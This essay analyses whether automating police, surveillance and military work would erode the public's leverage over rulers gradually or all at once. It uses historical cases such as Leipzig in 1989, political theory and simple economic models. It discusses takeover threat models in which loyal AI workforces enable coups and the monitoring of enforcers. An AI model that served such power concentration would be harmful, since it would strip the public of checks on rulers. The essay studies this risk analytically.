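# Does Automating Coercion Weaken Popular Leverage Gradually or All at Once?

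## Why rulers depend on the people who enforce their orders

Popular leverage is the public's ability to constrain a ruler because the soldiers, police, guards and officials who carry out the ruler's coercive orders may refuse them. These human enforcers come from the public, or the public can sometimes win them over, and a ruler who loses them can no longer arrest or disperse anyone. Coercive automation is the use of machines to do the enforcers' work, from surveillance and targeting to arrest and the use of force. If machines did all of that work, nobody would remain to refuse. It is less clear whether leverage would shrink with each task that machines take over, or hold up for most of the process and then fall quickly.

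The events in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 show this dependence. About 70,000 people marched through East Germany's second city that evening against the rule of the Socialist Unity Party (SED). According to *9 October in Leipzig*, an online history of the revolution, 8,000 members of the security forces stood ready at the central station to break up the march. The marchers had reason to expect violence. A week earlier, police with helmets, shields, batons and dogs had attacked a march of up to 20,000, according to *October 2, 1989*, a web page by the Runde Ecke museum in the city's former secret police headquarters. On 6 October the local newspaper had printed a threatening letter from a militia commander.

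At 6.35 p.m. the forces withdrew. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* reports that the Leipzig police chief suggested a retreat because the crowd was so large. Nobody could reach the SED leader Erich Honecker by phone, and the acting secretary of the Leipzig party, on his own authority, revoked the order to act. *9 October in Leipzig* instead emphasizes that no order to intervene came from Berlin. Both accounts may be true, if a local order stood and Berlin never confirmed it, but they differ on who made the decision. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the conductor Kurt Masur had called three party officials to his home that afternoon and warned them that shooting into the crowd could start a civil war. They had no answer to this, and joined in a broadcast statement that promised dialogue and called for calm.

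The officials in Leipzig gave way before anyone had tested whether the men would obey, and they faced a crowd almost nine times the size of their force. None of these accounts describes a mutiny in the police lines that night, so Leipzig is not a clear case of troops refusing to fire. It does show that an order to use force passes through many people, from the party leader in Berlin down to the man with the baton, and that any of them can stop it.

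### The argument that no one rules by strength alone

Étienne de La Boétie, a young French law student, made the same general point much earlier, in an essay he probably wrote in 1548 and Harry Kurz translated into English as *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1942). La Boétie observes that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like everyone else, and relies on his subjects for the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He argues that they don't need to attack the tyrant, because if they stop supporting him, he will fall like a colossus that has lost its pedestal.

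If a people could free themselves just by deciding to, tyranny would be hard to explain. La Boétie offers habit as one explanation. Later in his discourse he adds a second, which he calls the secret of domination: a chain of people who profit from the tyrant's rule. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and under those are six thousand who govern provinces or handle money. The chain continues down to a very large number of people who would lose something if the tyrant fell. La Boétie thinks armed guards offer little protection, and claims that Roman emperors were killed by their own archers more often than they were saved by them.

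Hume argues in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. He then narrows the claim by showing that even a despot needs the consent of the people who hold the weapons. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, against their will, but he still had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guards like men, by their opinion.

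Hume thinks a ruler cannot rely on fear alone. A tyrant who tried would frighten nobody, because as a single man "his bodily force can reach but a small way". Coercive automation weakens this premise, because machines extend a ruler's force and have no opinions he must court. He must still court the opinion of the people who build, repair and direct them.

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, listed the sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, the habits and beliefs that incline people to obey, material resources, and sanctions. All of these depend on people continuing to cooperate. Sharp was not writing about automation, but his list implies that machines would replace some kinds of support better than others. Armed drones could carry out sanctions and replace some of the human resources,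 but they would not directly add to a ruler's authority, and they would increase his need for certain skills.

All three writers leave a gap between what enforcers could do together and what any one of them will risk. A policeman who refuses alone goes to prison and somebody else takes his place. His refusal threatens the ruler when others follow it, so leverage in practice depends heavily on chains of refusal, in which each defection emboldens the next enforcer.

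### Refusal, bargaining and anticipation

Enforcers can hold a ruler back by refusing an order, by demanding pay or policy in return for obedience, or by seeming so unreliable that the ruler never gives the order. East Germany's workplace militia, the *Kampfgruppen der Arbeiterklasse*, did some of each in 1989. The state had set it up after the uprising of 1953 as a kind of civil-war army, and it had about 200,000 part-time fighters, most of them party members. The Stasi Mediathek's archive entry for a secret police report of 23 October 1989, *Einschätzung der Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen bei der Aktion "Jubiläum 40"* (an assessment of the militia's readiness around the state's fortieth anniversary), reports that many members protested early that year against training for street fighting, and the authorities had to drop the training plan. For that reason the authorities sent the militia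 out only here and there in the first days of October. Even then, many fighters resigned or refused because they did not want to move against "colleagues".

The refusals are the clearest evidence, and they came from a force that the party had picked largely from its own ranks. But one force's refusal weakens a ruler only to the extent that other forces can't replace it, and the state still had others. Around the anniversary on 7 October, according to the same account, the regular police and the secret police used force against demonstrators in several cities and arrested about 1,200 of them.

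The abandoned training plan was a small concession to people whose obedience the state needed, but such concessions have sometimes been very large. In *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of why democracies arose and how automation might undo them, von Knebel (2026) draws on historical work which holds that rulers found it easier to raise mass armies when they gave political rights to the men who served. He notes that most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars. The timing fits the argument but doesn't prove it, and von Knebel also discusses two other explanations, growing equality and the rising value of educated workers. These soldiers mostly faced foreign enemies, so the parallel with domestic coercion is loose, but in both cases the ruler needed willing men and made political concessions to get them.

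Enforcers' leverage over a ruler gives the public leverage only where the enforcers share the public's interests or will listen to it. When soldiers receive the vote in return for their service, their families and neighbours may gain it too. The six thousand in La Boétie's account were instead rewarded with plunder taken from the public. A well-paid palace guard can have strong leverage over a ruler while the population has almost none, so replacing that guard with machines would take little leverage from the population.

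Anticipation leaves the fewest traces. If a ruler expects disobedience and gives no order, there is no mutiny to count, so a tally of mutinies will understate how much enforcers constrain rulers. The motive is also hard to isolate. The Leipzig officials may have doubted their men, but they also faced a vast crowd and the prospect of civil war, which would have troubled a commander of perfectly obedient troops. Anticipation also depends on what the ruler believes, which may be wrong. A ruler who overrates his machines will give orders he would once have held back, while one who wrongly distrusts them will still act as if he needed the police.

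### Leverage as a curve

The automated share, *a*, is the fraction of coercive work that machines do. The refusal loss, *L*, is the fraction of a ruler's coercive capacity that disappears if all human enforcers refuse. *L* is 1 when humans do all the work, because their refusal leaves the ruler with nothing, and it is 0 when machines do all of it. The two views agree on these end points but disagree about how *L* falls as *a* rises from 0 to 1.

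On the gradual view, each increment of automation removes some leverage. The simplest version is a straight line, *L* = 1 − *a*, but any curve that keeps falling would also fit. On the threshold view, *L* stays close to 1 until *a* reaches a critical value, then drops to near 0. The table compares the straight line with a threshold at 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Automated share (*a*) | Refusal loss (*L*), gradual view | Refusal loss (*L*), threshold view |
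|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two views differ most just before the threshold. If three-quarters of the work is automated and the remaining enforcers all refuse, the ruler loses a quarter of his capacity on the gradual view and all of it on the all-at-once view. Real cases could fall in between, for example with leverage dropping in several steps.

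*L* measures the share of coercive capacity a ruler would lose in a general refusal, but not how likely a refusal is. In Leipzig it must have been close to 1 on both 2 October and 9 October, since people did practically all of the coercive work. Yet the police attacked on the first date and withdrew on the second. The size of the crowd and the nerve of the officials had changed in that week. *L* captures neither, so it is best read as a ceiling on popular leverage. It also doesn't show whether the capacity left after a refusal would be enough for the ruler to win, which depends on the opponent.

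The automated share, *a*, is also hard to measure, because it depends on the unit of work. If the unit is the hours that people would otherwise have spent, a state that uses software to watch its cameras could raise *a* substantially without changing how it arrests people.

### What may be smooth and what may be sudden

When people call the change gradual or sudden, they may be referring to what machines can do, how much of that capability a state has put to use, or the political consequences. Any of these can change gradually while another changes suddenly. Capability might improve a little every month while a government buys its whole robot police force in one budget. Or a breakthrough might make soldiers replaceable almost overnight, but cautious generals might take twenty years to replace them.

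The two curves show how the political effect changes with deployment, not with time, so even a straight line can produce a sudden loss of leverage. If a state went from an automated share of 0.2 to 0.9 within a year, the refusal loss on the gradual view would fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in that year. Likewise, a threshold could take decades to reach if deployment rose slowly.

Few writers say directly whether leverage would fall gradually or all at once, so both views are reconstructed here from what they say about related questions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues come closest to the gradual view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people's participation, and that even incremental AI progress can weaken people's influence as machines replace them. They write about human influence in general,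 so a gradual decline in the leverage of soldiers and police is an inference from their argument. Their argument also doesn't require the decline to be smooth throughout. They expect it to end in an effectively irreversible loss of influence, which suggests there is a point after which people could not regain it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from a premise Hume would have recognised, that even dictators rely on others to keep their power. The paper focuses on the danger of AI systems that fully replace human personnel and are loyal to one leader, who then needs no human supporters for a coup. That emphasis on full replacement fits a threshold better than a gradual decline, as does Hannah Arendt's suggestion that robot soldiers could end a ruler's dependence on human support. But the paper does not specify how popular leverage would fall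 as automation increases. It treats the danger from loyal AI workforces as depending on both capability and deployment, and expects significant automation in armies and governments well before full automation. It also says that control of a fraction of the armed forces might be enough for a coup. Von Knebel leaves the question open, writing that democracies could "gradually (or suddenly)" give way to dictatorships.

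## How each step of automation could reduce leverage

The straight line *L* = 1 − *a* follows if human and machine work add up. Suppose 10,000 enforcers do all of a ruler's coercive work, and machines then take over the jobs of 3,000 of them. If the remaining 7,000 all refuse, the machines keep working and the ruler loses 70% of his capacity. Replacing another 3,000 would reduce that loss to 40%. Every thousand replacements lower *L* by ten percentage points, whether they come early or late.

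Leverage can fall this way even if no enforcer loses a job. Suppose a ruler keeps all 10,000 enforcers and adds machines that do the work of another 5,000. If every enforcer refused orders, he would lose two-thirds of the combined capacity, whereas before he bought the machines he would have lost all of it.

The addition holds only if the machines can keep working without the people who refuse, which is a strong assumption for any system that people must repair and direct. But the gradual view doesn't depend only on the addition. Automation might also reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler has to buy, make refusal riskier for those who stay, or distance them from the people they harm. These changes could make a general refusal less likely, or obedience cheaper, even if *L* stayed the same.

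### Fewer people to keep loyal

Selectorate theory explains how leaders stay in power by rewarding the people they depend on. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, *S*, is everyone who might influence the choice of leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part whose support the leader needs. A challenger tries to draw members of this coalition away. Both the challenger and the leader offer a mix of public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, which go only to the coalition.

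In the version of the model in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024), such an offer costs *pg* + *Wz*, where *g* is the quantity of public goods, *p* is their price and *z* is the private reward to each of the *W* coalition members. This total must fit within the budget, and the leader loses power if any member of his coalition prefers the challenger's offer. The total cost of private rewards rises as the coalition grows, while a public good costs the same however many people benefit. Leaders with large coalitions therefore tend to provide more public goods.

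Suppose a ruler has to buy the loyalty of 10,000 enforcers, and a $20 million network of clinics would be worth $3,000 to each of them. Giving them the same benefit in cash would cost $30 million, so he builds the clinics, and the rest of the country can use them too. If automation reduces the number of enforcers he needs to 6,000, the cash costs only $18 million, so he pays them in cash instead and the public loses the clinics.

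In this example, the ruler would keep the clinics through the first 3,000 replacements, because paying the remaining 7,000 enforcers in cash instead would cost $21 million, more than the clinics. He would close them all at once when he needed fewer than about 6,700 enforcers. If a school programme cost $25 million and was worth as much to each enforcer, he would end it earlier, when he needed fewer than about 8,300. Each concession ends suddenly, but a ruler who makes many concessions at different costs would withdraw them one after another, so the overall decline could look gradual.

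A leader with a smaller coalition may also be able to pay each supporter less. In the standard model, a supporter who helps a challenger into power has a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the next coalition. If leaders draw 10,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000, that chance is 10%. If they need only 6,000, it is 6%, so he can expect to gain less by switching and the leader can pay him less to stay.

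Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors wrote about political institutions, so applying their theory to automation extends it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the related argument that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could concentrate power, because even dictators currently need a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, and its members can abandon or overthrow them.

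However, enforcers and the winning coalition are not the same group. A ruler can sack one constable without much risk, so that constable isn't essential in the model's sense, although the police as a whole may be. *W* hardly changes if machines replace people whom the ruler could easily have replaced with other people.

### Fewer enforcers for the same population

A ruler can also manage with fewer enforcers if each of them can do more. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) cites studies from 2013 and 2014 in which Chinese internet censorship was still mostly done by hand, by thousands of party and police employees. It reports that deep learning has since begun to assist these censors and sometimes to replace them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a large fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

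The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data to find targets and suggest strikes. According to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, a handful of operators can now do in seconds what took thousands of people two decades ago. An American intelligence official told Wired that the number of targets produced had risen from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 war with Iran. The official's figures are for a foreign war, and they count targets, not completed strikes.

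Finding someone is only part of coercion at home as well. Even if a system identifies every protester, the ruler still needs somebody to arrest them. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", and points out that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey.

Higher output per enforcer therefore does not necessarily reduce *L*. Suppose each of 10,000 officers can keep order among 100 people, and new software raises that to 400. The ruler then needs only 2,500 officers for the same million people. If the software is useless without an officer to act on its results, he still loses all ability to keep order when all 2,500 refuse. But he has three-quarters fewer officers to keep content, and he can be much more selective in choosing them.

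The opposition may become more productive too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, grants that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but argues that it also gives activists the means to organise and resist. If protests become larger or harder to predict, the ruler may need some of those officers back.

### Machines that watch the enforcers

Even without replacing anyone, rulers can make refusal harder by using machines to watch the people who work for them. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they want or do. AI is making officials easier to observe, since states collect more data on them and can now merge records that used to sit in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can use this information to find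 and punish, on a large scale, officials they consider disloyal.

Nagawa writes about civil servants, but it seems reasonable to infer that her argument applies to soldiers and police, because much of their disobedience also depends on nobody noticing. A patrol can deliberately arrive late, or an officer can claim he couldn't find a suspect whose address he knows. If an officer who lets a protester escape has a 5% chance of losing a year's pay, his expected loss is about two and a half weeks' pay. If software raises that chance to 50%, his expected loss rises to six months' pay, even though people still make every arrest and *L* is still close to 1.

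Monitoring should have less effect on open mutiny. Soldiers who put down their rifles in front of a crowd are not hiding anything, so better detection adds little to their risk at that moment. It could still matter beforehand if it lets the ruler identify soldiers who are discussing a refusal.

One Chinese case suggests that such monitoring can work, but that officials can fight it. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. In 2019, local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The system looked for corruption, not political disobedience, so the case is only indirect evidence about refusal. But these officials evidently still had enough leverage to resist increased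 monitoring. A ruler who depends on his police has some reason to avoid provoking them in the same way.

Monitoring could also take away the enforcers' control over what the ruler knows. Karpa and colleagues point out that heavy censorship can leave a central government dependent on regional officials or security services for information, and that they can exploit this dependence. Software that reads spending records or meeting schedules would give the ruler another source. But Gunitsky argues that the ruler would then depend on the engineers who run the software, who could delay an alert or change what gets flagged.

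Errors are a further limit. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma", in which a regime can choose which kind of mistake to tolerate but cannot avoid mistakes. The problem is worst when real threats are rare and when officials have reasons to manipulate the measurements. Suppose 100 of 10,000 enforcers would refuse an order to shoot, and a system correctly flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, then 495 of the 585 people on the list, or about 85%, are loyal. Punishing everyone on the list could create more disloyalty than it removes. A stricter standard of proof would spare most of the loyal enforcers but miss more of the real refusers.

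### Distance from the victim and from the decision

Remote operation keeps a person in charge of the weapon or vehicle but moves him away from the people he uses it against. Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of distance makes people more willing to obey. In the early 1960s, Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to another man, who was working with the experimenters. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he reported that 26 of 40 volunteers gave the maximum shock when the man was in another room and they could hear only his pounding on the wall. When he sat in the same room, 16 of 40 did, and when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 12 of 40 did.

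Distance from the person giving the orders, by contrast, reduced obedience. Only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed to the end when the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone. If both results carry over to policing, a ruler would get the most obedience from operators in a control room, far from the crowd and close to their commander. Officers working alone at scattered sites might be less obedient.

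These results may not carry over. Milgram's volunteers were not trained enforcers, and critics have argued that some of them doubted the shocks were real. Remote operators may also see their victims closely, since a drone's camera can follow one person for hours. The experiments are evidence that distance affects obedience, but they can't show how large the effect would be among police facing a crowd of their fellow citizens.

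Distance might matter more because it widens the choice of people a ruler can employ. Many of the East German militiamen who refused in 1989 did not want to move against "colleagues". An operator hundreds of miles away is less likely to recognise anyone on his screen, and he need not be a citizen. Rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners are less likely to have ties to the people they act against. Gunitsky notes that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company half a billion dollars in 2011 to build a foreign battalion for putting down internal revolts. With remote systems, a ruler could hire foreign operators without bringing them into the country.

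Software can also separate enforcers from the decision itself. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) treat the automation of discretionary decisions in government agencies as one way advanced AI could upset the balance between state power and individual liberty. Sania and colleagues compare six policing, surveillance and military systems and find that human oversight can become worthless when users don't follow the rules for it. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends could still refuse, but he no longer makes the judgement that might lead him to refuse.

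### Two checks that automation may weaken

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways the security apparatus keeps a government connected to human values. The government cannot antagonise its own forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand by while others do. These forces can also use their discretion to refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. AI could weaken both checks by automating much of the apparatus. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government.

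Governments might keep automating without ever setting out to escape popular leverage, because states compete with one another, machines may cost less than officials over time, and an AI system the government controls doesn't build an independent power base. Each purchase can therefore make sense on its own. This makes a long series of small steps plausible, but it doesn't show that each step would remove any leverage.

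The comparison with rentier states by Kulveit and colleagues comes closest to a claim about degree. A rentier state lives largely on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can act more independently of the public and can use their wealth to keep the army loyal. If dependence on enforcers works like dependence on taxpayers, reducing it should also give rulers more freedom gradually. But oil money and tax money are almost perfectly interchangeable, while machines and police officers may not be.

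The discussion of the security apparatus includes no curve showing how leverage falls as automation increases, and no critical level of automation. The two checks it describes might weaken from the first step, or they might hold until automation is nearly complete.

### When the remaining enforcers are indispensable

The main objection to the gradual view is that replacing some enforcers does little to reduce leverage while the ruler still needs the rest. If machines take over 3,000 desk jobs but only people can make arrests, the other 7,000 enforcers perform a bottleneck task, one the system cannot work without. They could still stop the whole system by refusing, so *L* would remain at 1 instead of falling to 0.7 as in the additive case.

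The automation plans that governments have announced are partial. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These plans concern civil administration, but a police force that automated half its work could likewise remain completely dependent on the people who did the other half.

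The objection succeeds against the formula *L* = 1 − *a*. But a ruler decides what to concede partly by how likely a refusal is and how much it takes to prevent one, and both can change while *L* stays at 1. In the example, automating the desk jobs reduces the number of people he must keep loyal from 10,000 to 7,000. Selectorate theory implies that some public benefits that were worth providing for the larger group will no longer be worth their cost.

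Concessions to the wider public could shrink even earlier. Karpa and colleagues cite work by Pan (2020) and Xu (2021) which shows that better surveillance lets governments reduce people's readiness to revolt by the same amount with less public spending. This effect doesn't require machines to arrest anyone, but it comes from a weaker threat of revolt, not directly from a weaker threat that police will refuse orders.

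Partial automation also lets the ruler choose which enforcers to keep. Suppose 4,000 of the original 10,000 enforcers sympathise with the protesters. When machines take over the desk jobs, the ruler could dismiss 3,000 sympathisers and move loyal desk staff onto the streets. The 7,000 people who make the arrests would then include only 1,000 sympathisers, or about 14% of the force instead of 40%. He would still lose everything in a general refusal, but he would have much less reason to expect one, and he might give orders he would previously have held back. He would have to know who the sympathisers were, and machine monitoring could help him identify them.

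The remaining enforcers could demand more. If they know that nobody can replace them, 7,000 may be able to extract as much from the ruler as 10,000 did, or band together against further automation, as the Chinese officials did against Zero Trust. But they could take their gains as higher pay or better housing for themselves, which the ruler could fund partly by spending less on everyone else. The public would then have less leverage over him, even though the enforcers had as much as before.

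## How leverage could last until the last indispensable jobs are automated

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argues that no government has ever ruled by violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who relies mainly on torture needs the support of his secret police and their informers. She names robot soldiers as a possible exception, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and could conceivably let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button.

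Arendt distinguishes power, which is people's ability to act together, from violence, which depends on tools such as guns and bombs. A government has power as long as enough people support it. Even a well-armed ruler needs some power, because other people have to agree to fire his weapons. Arendt accepts that violence can defeat power. Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), quotes her view that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" against an enemy like Stalin. But on her account even Stalin depended on the people who carried out his massacres.

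Arendt's condition is that machines replace people completely, and she doesn't discuss what would happen if they did half of the work, or nine-tenths of it. The threshold view is therefore an inference from her argument, though a natural one, since a dependence that ends only when the last person is replaced must last until then. The timing has been much harder to predict. In *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of the argument, Arendt (1969) repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", but armies still need a great many people more than fifty years later.

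Robot soldiers alone might not meet her condition. Berkowitz points out in the same Hannah Arendt Center essay that somebody has to build, program and maintain drones, so no tyrant is fully independent. He adds that programmers and electricians can justify their work far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can. If he is right, a ruler could one day depend completely on such workers, so that *L* would still be 1, even though the chance of them refusing him would be close to 0.

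### Work in which every task is indispensable

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Michael Kremer, 1993) models work that fails if any part of it fails. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, output is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, where each *q* is how well somebody does one of the *n* tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. He used it to explain, among other things, why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries. He wasn't writing about coercion, but the model fits some kinds of coercion well.

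Suppose a ruler wants to break a strike by jailing its organisers. His forces have to identify them, find them, send a team, make the arrests and hold the prisoners. If they do each task at 0.95, the result is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If machines do four of the tasks perfectly but the people who make the arrests refuse, the result is 0, the same as if people were needed for all five tasks and refused to do any of them. *L* therefore stays at 1 until machines take over the last of the five tasks, when it falls to 0.

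The threshold need not come at the end of automation. Even if a ruler employs people to write press releases about arrests, he can jail organisers without their help. Leverage lasts until machines can do the last indispensable task, which could happen while people still hold many other jobs.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a less extreme argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, an economy combines many tasks that only partly substitute for one another, and machines take over more of them over time. The automated tasks become cheap and plentiful, but doing more of them adds little unless the other tasks keep up. Growth can therefore depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, and the people who do them can keep a large share of income even when machines do almost everything else.

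If coercion works like this, then a ruler who doubles his cameras gains little while the same 500 officers have to make all the arrests. Each officer becomes more valuable to him as the rest of the system improves, because each has more flagged suspects to arrest. So partial automation might even give the remaining enforcers more leverage.

Rulers can protect themselves by keeping several forces that can do the same job, as East Germany did in 1989. This duplication doesn't change *L*, which is calculated as if every enforcer refuses, but it makes a total refusal much less likely. If two forces each had a one in ten chance of refusing, and neither influenced the other, both would refuse only one time in a hundred.

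### From the straight line to the threshold in one formula

The additive case, in which machines simply keep working without the people, and the case in which everything stops are two settings of a standard economic formula. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that a single fixed number describes how easily one input can replace another:

*Y* = [*aM*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*H*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

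*Y* is the ruler's coercive capacity, *M* is machine input, *H* is human input, and the weight *a* is the automated share. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and a higher σ means machines can more easily make up for missing people. Applying the formula to coercion is an illustration, not a published estimate.

When *M* and *H* are both 1, machines and people each put normal effort into their own tasks, and full capacity *Y* is 1 for any value of *a*. If all the humans refuse, *H* falls to 0. For ρ between 0 and 1, the ruler is left with *a*^(1/ρ), so *L* = 1 − *a*^(1/ρ). When σ is 2, for example, ρ is 0.5 and *L* = 1 − *a*². A ruler who has automated half the work would then lose 75% of his capacity in a general refusal.

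When σ is 1 or less, no amount of machine input can fully replace people. For example, when σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/[*a*/*M* + (1 − *a*)/*H*]. As *H* approaches 0, the term (1 − *a*)/*H* grows without limit, so capacity falls to 0. *L* is therefore 1 at every automated share below 1, as in Kremer's model. The table gives *L* for this case and for three higher elasticities.

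| Automated share (*a*) | Fully interchangeable (additive case) | σ = 2 | σ = 1.1 | σ of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At σ = 2 there is no threshold, but most of the loss comes late. The public loses only 0.04 of *L* when the first fifth of the work is automated, and 0.36 when the last fifth is. At σ = 1.1 people are not strictly indispensable, but the pattern looks very much like a threshold. *L* is still 0.91 when machines do 80% of the work, and drops to 0.43 by the time they do 95%.

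The result is very sensitive to σ. At an automated share of 0.8, leverage would be almost intact if σ were 1.1 and mostly gone if it were 2, and it would be hard to tell which value applied to a real police force. σ could also change. A machine that can only patrol a fence can't replace riot police who walk out, but a general-purpose robot might be able to after a software update. If such robots raised σ from 1 to 2 while the automated share stayed at 0.8, *L* would fall from 1 to 0.36 even though machines had not taken over any more tasks in normal times, so tracking only how many enforcers had lost their jobs would not reveal the fall.

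### When only some people refuse

These values of *L* assume that everybody refuses, which is rare. If σ is 0.5, a general refusal would eliminate all of the ruler's capacity at any automated share below 1. But if human input only halves, his loss falls gradually with automation, with no threshold, from 0.50 of his capacity when nothing is automated to 0.33 when half the work is and 0.17 when machines do 80% of it. The next table shows how his loss changes as more people refuse.

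| Automated share (*a*) | Half refuse | 90% refuse | 99% refuse | All refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold appears only as refusal approaches unanimity. When machines do 95% of the work, a ruler loses all his capacity if every enforcer refuses, but keeps 69% of it if one in ten stays loyal. He therefore needs only a tenth of his police force to be loyal, and he can choose that tenth carefully.

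For very small refusals, the formula implies that the ruler's loss falls in a straight line as automation rises, whatever the elasticity. If 1% of the enforcers refuse, the ruler loses about (1 − *a*) times 1% of his capacity, which is 1% with no automation and 0.2% when machines do 80% of the work. A mutiny usually begins with a few people, so its first effects would weaken with each step of automation even where *L* remained at 1. This is a serious problem for the threshold view, because a ruler who can withstand the first few refusals has more time to punish those who refuse before others join them.

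Foot-dragging has a similar effect in the five-task example. If people do all five tasks at half effort, the ruler's capacity falls to 0.5⁵, or about 3% of its full level. If machines do four tasks perfectly and people do the fifth at half effort, it falls only to 50%.

All of this assumes that the people who stay can cover for those who leave. Riot police can to some extent, since one officer can usually replace another. But other jobs need knowledge that only a few people have, and if those few refuse, even a large, loyal majority may be useless.

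### Arrest as the last mile

Lian, a researcher at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, applies the logistics term "last mile", the final stretch from the depot to the customer's door, to the gap between seeing and enforcing. Lian expects autocrats' costs to rise in unexpected ways.

Arrests might be among the last tasks to be automated because they require skills that camera surveillance doesn't. An officer has to enter an unfamiliar building, pick the right man out of a family that resembles him, restrain him without killing him and get him past his neighbours. Somebody then has to guard and feed him for months. As long as only people can do this work, *L* stays at 1 in the O-ring model.

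However, a task that can't be automated, such as arrest, can still become less important if the ruler has another way to get what he wants. Instead of sending officers to arrest a dissident, he could freeze the dissident's bank account or cancel their travel permit. Suppose he used to jail 1,000 dissidents a year but now silences 900 this way and jails the other 100. If his officers refuse to make arrests, he loses his hold over 100 dissidents instead of all 1,000.

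These substitutes have limits. The bank's staff could refuse to freeze the account. People who have lost their savings may also decide they have little to lose by going to the main square, and the ruler then needs somebody to clear it. He could use armed drones, since killing people is probably easier to automate than arresting them. But if he needs the strikers' labour, he has a reason not to kill them. Forethought warns that this restraint could disappear too, because AI workers might replace people who strike or practise civil disobedience after a coup.

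Setting and correcting the machines may also be hard to automate. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* uses China as its example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its prediction system and then abruptly loosens it. Presumably somebody has to notice that the system has gone wrong and tell the ruler, who may not want to hear it. If software can't do that reliably, he will still need officials whose judgement he trusts, though perhaps only a few.

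### The engineers as a new palace guard

Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at the state broadcaster Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) pairs her protest with a 2024 remark by Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, that a growing number of RT's anchors were not real people. In a later interview, which Gunitsky quotes, Simonyan was pleased that these anchors needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes.

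Whoever makes a synthetic news anchor could presumably have it deliver an anti-war message, even though there is no studio for a colleague to run into. Propaganda is not coercion, but replacing police with machines may similarly move the opportunity to refuse from officers to the people who run the software.

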